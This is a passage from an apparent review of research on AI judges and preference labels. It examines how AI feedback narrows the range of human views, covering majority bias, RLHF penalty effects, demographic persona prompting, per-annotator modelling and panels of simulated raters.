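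People's preferences differed far more within countries than between them. This is surprising because the two axes separate countries well in the survey they come from. The researchers suggest that preferences followed this pattern because the requests were everyday ones. A country's average views on God and abortion are apparently a poor predictor of what its people want from advice on public speaking, which is a reason for caution about using the cultural map to predict whose preferences an AI judge will share.

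These results describe what models write, and models may favor different answers when they judge. GPT-4o was asked which answer was more traditional, not which was better. A model that never gives a religious answer unprompted might still rate one highly when another model writes it.

### Making the candidates differ

As a remedy, the researchers propose having one model write all four answers together rather than sampling each independently. They gave the model the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value.

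Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether this matters for training by trying to teach two Llama models each of the four values in turn, using requests from PRISM. A GPT-4o judge, told which value to look for, labelled the candidate responses. When one model or 21 models wrote the candidates independently, fine-tuning barely changed the Llama models, which beat their original versions about half the time. When a single model wrote all four candidates together, the win rate rose to around 70–90%.

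The same GPT-4o judge determined the win rates, so they partly measure how well the models learned what that judge labels as traditional. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge matched the hand labels 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% of the time for the other axis. These errors matter less when comparing the sets of candidates, since the same judge labelled all of them. The experiment also shows that AI labels can convey values that models seldom express by default, as long as the instructions specify those values and the candidates include them.

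The Community Alignment dataset applies this method to human labels. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is a default answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for sameness without using value axes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, they put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were. When a single model answered a request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The similarity between answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

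Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a wedding toast, whoever writes them. They attribute much of the measured similarity to this, though some remains after they allow for it. They also dispute the best-known example, in which metaphors about time supposedly fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. They don't settle whether the wider effect is real, but they find that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, which fits the results of negatively correlated sampling.

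A study of AI feedback that relies on labels therefore needs varied candidate replies. If all four replies to the bereaved user are secular, a religious rater and a secular AI judge may well choose the same one, and the labels won't show that the two differ.

### Why agreement favours the majority

Suppose the candidates do vary, and 60% of people prefer the secular reply in comparisons like this one. An AI judge that always chooses the secular reply will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that reproduces the human split, choosing the secular reply 60% of the time and the religious one 40%, will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the benchmark uses majority labels, the first judge scores 100% and the second 60%. A developer who picks the judge or prompt with the highest agreement will therefore pick the one that always chooses the majority's preferred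 reply.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves a related result about its test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person's label and the AI judge's label fit the remaining annotators' labels. The average advantage probability is the share of these comparisons in which the judge does at least as well as the person. According to the paper's theorem, a judge gets a perfect score on this measure if it always gives the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the mean. If four people rate an answer 1, 1, 5 and 5, the optimal rating is 3, which none of them gave.

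The proof shows that following the majority is enough for a perfect score, but not that it is necessary. Suppose three annotators and an AI judge choose between two options. Two annotators choose A, while the third annotator and the judge choose B. If we leave out one of the A voters, the remaining two annotators are split, so the judge and the left-out annotator each match one of them. If we leave out the B voter, that annotator and the judge both match neither of the remaining two. Every comparison is a tie, and ties count in the judge's favour. A judge that sided with the lone dissenter on every split item, and with all three annotators on the unanimous ones, would therefore also get a perfect score.

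Such a judge would also pass the full test, because the test makes an allowance for AI labels being cheaper, and that allowance is enough for a judge that always ties. With more annotators, the two judges get different results. If four people choose A and one chooses B, a judge that chooses B loses to all four who chose A. So although a judge gets a higher simple agreement rate by following the majority, passing this test with the minimum of three annotators wouldn't show which side of a disagreement it takes.

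At least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on nine of their ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, the only one in which people compared two chatbots' conversations. The researchers also recognise that a majority can be the wrong target. In hate speech, often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices the offence. They suggest giving more weight to items that one person flagged, to annotators from minority groups, or to particular labels. Each option requires the developer to decide beforehand which minority opinions should count.

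### What AI judges do when people are split

An AI judge that recognised a real disagreement between people could call the comparison a tie. To test whether AI judges do this, Zhang and colleagues, who studied diverging preferences, sorted comparisons by how people had voted and counted how often a prompted judge named a winner.

| How people voted | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
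|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named fewer winners when people found the answers equally good. But when people had strong and opposite preferences, it named a winner at least as often as when they agreed. It seems to have recognised when people saw little difference between the answers, but not when they were divided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges promote the majority's preference. This is plausible, but the table shows only how often the judge named a winner, not which answer it preferred.

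Their results on refusals do show the judge favouring some kinds of answer over others. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of its verdicts and the refusal in 18%. When both answers were refusals, those that recommended professional help won 77% of the time, while those that simply said the chatbot could not comply won 22%. For ambiguous requests, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

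These leanings can affect a whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a set of real requests used to rank chatbots. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. Some people prefer the refusal in such cases, but a developer who trained on the judge's verdicts would have no labels reflecting that preference.

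Reward models that give each answer a single score have the same difficulty. Treating a small score gap as the sign of a divisive pair gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues did better by training the reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a reply that some people love and others hate gets a high variance. Another version, which predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, identified divisive pairs in HelpSteer2 with an AUROC of 0.65.

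They suggest removing such pairs or handling them separately. Removing them prevents training from pushing the chatbot to one side, but it also leaves the chatbot's existing habits in place. A model that already wrote almost only secular replies would keep doing so.

Jiang and colleagues collected many more ratings per item, with 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four prompted judges. For the language models, the score was the probability the model assigned to the answer. The scores correlated clearly less with the human averages for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the annotators.

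The drop probably overstates how badly AI judges handle disagreement. When all the answers in a set are about equally good, their average ratings differ little, and any rater's correlation with those averages will fall. Disagreement also makes the averages less precise. With 25 ratings per answer, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the average a standard error of 0.1, while a standard deviation of 1.5 gives it a standard error of 0.3. Comparing one held-out person's ratings with the average of the other 24 on the same answers would show how much of the drop is particular to AI judges.

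Jiang and colleagues average people's ratings because they want a reward model to give similar scores to answers that people like equally overall, and they report that current models often don't. But a model that matched the averages perfectly would give the same score to an answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 and one that half of people rate 1 and the other half rate 5.

### From split labels to a trained chatbot

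Even labels that preserve a disagreement can produce a chatbot that takes one side. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight, β, and training maximises the average score minus the weighted penalty. If training reaches the best possible result, the chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. With two possible answers and a well-fitted Bradley-Terry reward model, this becomes

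odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (odds of A in the labels)^(1/β)

Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to write the secular reply and the religious one. If 60% of the human labels favour the secular reply, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. Suppose an AI judge chooses the secular reply in 95% of these comparisons, which gives odds of 19 and a gap of 2.944. The table shows how often the trained chatbot writes the secular reply.

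| Penalty β | Human labels split 60/40 | AI labels split 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the split in the labels, so switching from human to AI labels cuts the share of religious replies from 40% to 5%. At β = 0.1, the share is only 1.7% even with human labels. The choice of rater therefore matters most when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, the chatbot ends up narrow with either set of labels, and the AI judge is mostly not the cause. The result depends on the ratio of the scores to β, so doubling all of the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

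A developer can't simply raise β to undo the AI judge's lean, because the penalty applies to every request. A value of about 7.3 would bring the AI-labelled chatbot back to 60%. But suppose people and the AI judge both prefer a correct answer to a dangerous mistake 95% of the time, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either. At β = 7.3, it would still make the mistake 40% of the time. To avoid this, the reward model would have to give a smaller score gap to the pair that divides people, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly don't.

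The penalty also preserves the starting model's range of views, which may already be narrow. In that case, a strong penalty can limit changes that people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer the religious reply, but the chatbot writes it only 4% of the time before training. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the share rises to just 5.9%. With a weaker one (β = 0.1), it rises to 71%.

Majority voting narrows the range of views in human labels before this stage. Suppose 60% of people prefer the secular reply and a developer keeps only the majority verdict of a randomly chosen panel. A panel of three will favour the secular reply 65% of the time, a panel of five 68%, a panel of 25 85% and a panel of 101 98%. Adding raters therefore makes the labels less representative of the 60–40 split, because larger panels are more likely to pick the reply that most people prefer. The effect is small with the usual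 panel of three to five, and developers can avoid it by keeping every individual label. An AI judge that has learned to predict the majority behaves more like the panel of 101.

### Whether human labels would preserve more

One argument for AI feedback is that human feedback can come from very few people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, one of the most widely used, had 115 annotators, and that 28 of them supplied most of the preferences. If those 28 were a random sample, there would be a 24% chance that none of them held a view shared by 5% of the population. Replacing them with an AI judge might therefore narrow the range of views less than it seems.

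But a random sample of 28 people would include someone with that view about three times in four, and that person's labels would enter the data. A single AI judge that didn't share the view would leave it out every time. The real annotators were not a random sample, so this comparison overstates how varied their views were. One dissenter in 28 also has little effect on a reward model. Still, the members of a small group will usually disagree with each other on more questions than a single AI judge answers inconsistently.

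*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an early large dataset of AI labels, combines varied answers with a single rater. GPT-4 scored 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions. To vary the answers, the researchers drew them from 17 models of different sizes and families and gave the models different principles to follow. They regarded subjectivity in the ratings as a source of error, so they tried to make the labels uniform by giving GPT-4 detailed scoring standards for four qualities and having it score all four answers to an instruction together. Uniform scoring makes sense for truthfulness and following instructions, but it also removes variation that would be informative if people disagree about what is helpful.

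Cui and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on GPT-4's labels against human preferences in four other datasets, and it predicted 66.8% of them on average. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, but the added data came from the same sources as three of the four tests. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels seem to have taught the reward model patterns specific to those datasets more than a broader range of preferences. These are overall agreement rates, so they can't show whether either version served minority views better.

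A stronger argument for AI feedback is that a developer can choose the AI judge's principles openly. Thousands of people could help write the judge's instructions, whereas few people outside a company can influence 28 contractors. Drawing a principle at random for each comparison, as in *Constitutional AI*, could also preserve disagreement. If 60% of the public wanted secular replies to grief and 40% wanted religious ones, the developer could write a principle for each side and draw them in those proportions. A judge that always followed the principle it was given would then produce labels split 60/40, which is likely to be closer to the public's views than the labels from a small group of contractors.

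This works only if the drafters keep principles that contradict one another. A public process that selects the statements most people accept would drop both principles about grief, and the judge would then follow its own leaning. Even with both principles, training would preserve the split only if the penalty were strong enough, for the reasons given above.

Popular principles can also hide disagreements. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But some people who asked for truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant the opinions of experts, and some meant a willingness to state unpopular views. An AI judge told to prefer the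 more truthful answer would have to apply one of these meanings, or a mixture of them, to millions of comparisons. People also disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safeguards should be.

The study's figures are rough. Participants wrote about 40 words on average, so someone who didn't mention a value may still want it, and two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study also gives no reason to prefer human labels. Many participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks, which a written principle can express but a record that someone preferred A to B can't.

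The public has had little part in writing such principles so far. The best-known attempt to include it, Collective Constitutional AI, involved Americans, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that the only participatory effort they could find included only US citizens. They say developers have otherwise mostly handled other perspectives by adding a principle, such as choosing the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The judge then has to predict what would offend several billion people with differing views. Public drafting could widen the range of views in AI labels, but so far there is evidence of this for at most one country.

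A direct test would train two chatbots that differ only in whether their labels come from people or an AI. Lee and colleagues trained such a pair but reported overall win rates and the share of harmless answers, which don't show whose preferences each chatbot met. A win rate of 60% could mean that everyone prefers the chatbot's answers six times in ten, or that 60% of people always prefer them and the rest never do. Community Alignment has much of what a better test needs, including varied candidate answers and 2,582 requests with labels from at least ten people. Researchers could have an AI judge label the same comparisons, train one chatbot on every individual human label and the other on the AI labels, and sample many answers from each. They could then check how often each chatbot writes the kinds of answer that 40%, 20% or 10% of people prefer. They would need to repeat the test at several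 values of β, since with a weak penalty each chatbot might give nearly the same answer every time.

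## Attempts to make AI judges represent particular people

If an AI judge resembles some people more than others, a developer could try to make it judge more like a chosen group or person. The simplest method is sociodemographic prompting, which tells a model to judge as a person with stated traits would. Developers can also show the model examples of one person's past judgements, or fine-tune it on labels from many identified annotators. Profiles had little effect on the reward models that Elle tried to steer, but they should work better on a language model that follows instructions.

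A profile can be as short as one sentence placed before the usual question, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". Some researchers instead ask the model how offensive a white person would find the text, or write an interview in which the model first introduces itself. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) sorts prompts from 47 papers by how they assign the role and the words they use for the traits. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), an early large study, found that the effect of a profile varied with the model, the task and the prompt's design.

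### Matching an average and matching a spread

An AI judge can match a group's average rating without matching the differences between its members. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini) gives the example of a Reddit comment that mocks old men for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

| Raters | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Average |
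|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

Suppose a judge plays each of these eight people in turn and answers 3 every time. Its answer is half a point above both the men's and the women's average, but it matches the ratings of two of the four men and only one of the four women. On the alignment score from the survey studies, where 1 means identical distributions, it gets 0.875 with the men and 0.625 with the women. A judge that answered 2.5 every time would match both averages but none of the eight people, since nobody gave the comment a 2.5.

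Matching the spread doesn't guarantee correct predictions about individuals either. A judge could produce the women's four ratings but assign each to the wrong woman. This wouldn't affect the training of an ordinary reward model, which has no term for the rater, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what a particular woman thinks.

### Whom demographic profiles helped

Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets. Each model rated the texts with no profile, with a profile giving one trait (gender, age, race or education), and with a profile combining two traits. They compared the probabilities a model gave the five options with the ratings of people who matched the profile. Their data contain 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

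With no profile, most models were closest to white and college-educated annotators and about equally close to men and women. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five matched better with a profile, two were unchanged and five matched worse. The base models improved by only 0.014 on average, so even with a profile they were still a worse match, on average, than instruction-tuned models without one, which had started 0.077 ahead. Larger models matched people better overall, but profiles didn't help them more than smaller models.

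Among the instruction-tuned models, profiles tended to raise alignment with white annotators and men and to lower it with Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. Telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its alignment with Black annotators by 0.033 over the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness. On a five-option scale, that is equivalent to moving 35% of the model's probability one option in the wrong direction. The profile for white men raised alignment by 0.009 over the three tasks.

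The losses weren't limited to one prompt wording, since the interview prompt's average effect on instruction-tuned models was also negative for all 16 groups. But the human data are limited. Each text had about six ratings in total, and many had only one from a Black or Asian annotator. The 95% interval for the loss with Black women, 0.051 to 0.132, excludes zero but is wide, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

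Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found a less consistent pattern in nine mostly older models. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black annotators would find a comment, but made no difference to GPT-4. It increased both models' errors in predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Some models, including GPT-3.5, often refused to give a rating, especially when the offensiveness prompt named a group such as Black people. Sun and colleagues compared predictions with group averages, so their results can't show whether a profile reproduces the spread of ratings within a group. Both studies used offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, so they aren't independent evidence about the groups.

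### Where the profiles moved the judges

To see why profiles did harm, Occhipinti and colleagues compared each group's real difference from the average annotator with the change its profile caused in the instruction-tuned models. The figures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
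| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models rated them as more offensive when asked to answer as a woman. Asian annotators found the emails slightly less polite than the average annotator did, but the models rated them as more polite when asked to answer as an Asian person. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile leads the model to apply a stereotype of how the group reacts.

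For Black annotators, the stereotype is only part of the explanation. The profile moved the models' ratings in the right direction but too far. If the models had started at the average of all annotators, the profile would have brought them closer to Black annotators, from 0.052 below to 0.028 above. The instruction-tuned models lost alignment because the upward shift moved their offensiveness ratings away from people's. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more alignment fell (a correlation of −0.93). The models' politeness ratings started well below people's (0.38 against 0.58), so profiles that raised them tended to help whether or not the named group gave higher ratings.

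A profile therefore seems largely to change how severely the judge rates. Calibrating the judge to people's average ratings first would test more fairly what the profile adds, and it takes relatively few human labels. A change in severity would also matter less for preference labels, which depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, but neither study tested profiles on pairs of answers.

### The stereotyping objection

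*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues against such simulations because a model may get a group's views wrong and may make the group's members look more alike than they are. Its evidence comes from studies of four language models and 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. The raised offensiveness ratings for women are an example of the first problem, and a judge that answers 3 for all four women is an example of the second.

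Differences between groups can disappear too. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that a model often gives very similar answers when playing members of groups that disagree substantially. This fits the earlier result for Solar, whose hate speech labels barely changed with the person it played. Profiles can hide some differences and exaggerate others, such as the one between men and women, if their effect on the model's answers has little to do with how the groups really differ.

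Better knowledge of the groups would solve only part of the problem, because traits explain little of the variation between people, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also notes. Even a judge that accurately predicted how Black women tend to rate a comment would be wrong about the many who rate it differently. The natural alternative is to drop the profile and learn from a person's own labels.

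### Fine-tuning on individual annotators

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared the value of knowing a person's demographic traits with that of having the person's own labels. They combined five datasets, with 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a given person would rate a given text. One version of the model received only the text. A second also received the person's race, age, gender and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary number identifying the person, such as "unique identifier 42". The number helps only if the model has learned from the training labels how that person rates.

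When the model had seen the annotators but not the texts, the traits improved its predictions a little and the identifier improved them much more. Adding the traits to the identifier made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, neither helped much. The identifiers could not have helped, because a new number carries no information about the annotator. But if the model had learned how older women tend to rate emails, the traits should have improved its predictions for an older woman outside the training data.

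Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of the four traits from those with a common one to find out why traits had helped. The gains came mostly from people with unique combinations. Their traits worked like an identifier, so the model could learn one person's habits without learning anything about a group.

The result may reflect the data as much as the method. All the annotators were American, and traits have small effects on these ratings, so the model may have had little to learn from them. Even the best versions were only moderately accurate. But identifiers also brought the model's predicted distributions closer to the real ones on texts that divided people, where using a single judge loses the most information.

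### Examples from one person's past judgements

Fine-tuning isn't always possible, so in *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead put a few of a person's earlier judgements in the prompt. They recruited 32 professional annotators to compare answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset by choosing A, B or neutral. Each of the two tasks had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator judged 100 pairs of answers per task. The examples in the prompt came from 40 of these pairs, and the other 60 were used to test the predictions.

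The examples came in four forms. Some contained only the annotator's choice. Others added a log of clicks and scrolling, an explanation the annotator recorded while watching a replay of their own work, or both. He and colleagues tried each form with one, two, four and eight examples and with four language models, for a total of 64 set-ups.

| Method | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
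|---|---|---|
| General judge, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with the person's examples, average of 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Always guessing the person's most common label | about 50% | about 47% |

Explanations helped, but click logs tended to lower accuracy. Some of the gain depended on using the person's own examples, because predictions made with other annotators' examples were 2.8 points worse on harmlessness and 4.4 points worse on helpfulness. On harmlessness, however, the average set-up was no better than guessing the person's most common label, and on helpfulness it was not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples beat that guess by eight or nine points, but it was among the best of 64 set-ups on the same test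 pairs, so its accuracy would probably be lower with new annotators. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three set-ups reliably beat their own model's general judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

People who often choose neutral are hard to simulate because the models rarely do. The general judges chose it at most 4% of the time, while people chose it 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness. Giving the models examples raised their rate to between 10% and 20%. If a person chooses neutral for 60 of 100 pairs and the judge does so for only 15, the judge will mislabel at least 45 pairs. On helpfulness, predictions tended to be less accurate for annotators who chose neutral more often (a correlation of −0.89).

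The choice of examples may add to this problem. For the step that decides whether the person has any preference, He and colleagues used equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples. With eight examples, the model would see four neutral judgements whether the person chose neutral 20% or 80% of the time. Stating the person's actual rate of neutral judgements in the prompt would be a simple improvement to test.

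On harmlessness, the correlation was only −0.27. Some people with an extreme habit may be easy to simulate once the model has seen a few examples. The general judges matched one annotator on 5% to 18% of the harmlessness pairs, which suggests that this person nearly always chose neutral. With four examples, average accuracy for this annotator was 78%.

People who disagree with the group are harder to simulate for a different reason. If a general judge already leans toward the majority's answer, it can predict a conventional person fairly well without examples. For a dissenter, the examples have to show when the person departs from the majority, and eight pairs can't cover many kinds of disagreement. Predictions were less accurate for annotators who more often differed from the others who judged the same pairs, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. This remained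 true after adjustment for neutral labels, though less certainly on helpfulness.

When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge chose the annotator's label 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Always following the majority would score zero on these pairs, and picking one of the three options at random would score 33%. He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same pairs twice, so some of the errors may come from annotators who wouldn't repeat their own choices.

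### The cost in labels and privacy

Using data from individuals avoids stereotypes, but it works only for people who have supplied labels. In the PersonaJudge study, judging a pair took just under a minute, and explaining the judgement took about five minutes more. Eight explained examples would therefore take roughly 45 to 50 minutes, and the same person could label about 50 pairs directly in that time. The simulated judge saves work only if it labels many more than 50 pairs, and more than four in ten of its labels may be wrong.

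Labels like these are also personal data, and removing names may not protect the annotators. The results of Orlikowski and colleagues show that four ordinary traits can single out a person in a dataset of a few hundred annotators. Explanations reveal more than traits because they record a person's reasons in their own words. A model that predicts someone's judgements well could also predict their views on questions they never agreed to answer. For any practical use, He and colleagues recommend consent, transparency and human oversight, and they warn against treating the method as a replacement for real evaluators.

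### Whether a panel would restore the lost range

A developer could replace one AI judge with a panel of simulated people and keep every vote. The labels would then show disagreement, but possibly on the wrong comparisons. Suppose real people all agree on 50 comparisons, because one answer contains an obvious mistake, and split evenly on another 50. Over the whole set, a quarter of their votes go to the less popular answer. A panel that split 75–25 on every comparison would produce the same overall rate, but its labels would imply that a quarter of people prefer the answer with the mistake and that most people agree on the contested comparisons.

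*Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) argues for using panels of AI judges to evaluate user interfaces. Its method bases varied personas on earlier evidence, has them deliberate, and keeps each one's rating. The panel matched human judgement much more closely than a single simple judge, and its individual ratings showed disagreements between user groups on particular qualities. The improvement came mainly from the personas and the evidence behind them, and less from averaging out random variation.

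*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Four models labelled 825 utterances as each of two experts, using personas drawn from the experts' doctoral theses, and again without a persona. The labels clustered more by model than by persona, so GPT-5.1's labels as one expert still resembled its labels as the other. A simulated discussion between the two personas also recovered the experts' consensus no better than the more accurate persona alone. The main study instead used models from several companies. This probably adds some variety, but Hossain and colleagues found that different AI judges also make correlated errors.

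A shared preference space would allow a more direct check. An analyst could anchor the space to human ratings, place each panel member in it separately, and see whether each one falls near the person it is supposed to represent. If 100 personas built on one model all fall in the same small region, they have similar preferences despite their different prompts.

AI judges should also be tested on each group separately. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a model can stand in for human annotators, using the safety ratings in DICES. Four models passed when the test used all the annotators: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in each of the 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed with Latino annotators. A stricter version of the test also fails a model that increases agreement among the raters. This comes closer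 to testing whether a model narrows the range of human ratings, but the researchers have tried it only in simulations.

On this evidence, a panel of demographic personas would mostly only appear to restore the range of human judgments. A panel built from individual people's labels could restore some of it, at least for the people who supplied the labels. It would represent decisive, conventional people best and still miss many of the dissenters that a single judge misses. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* instead proposes using human labels to correct the AI labels, and collecting more human labels from the groups that models predict worst, such as people over 50.
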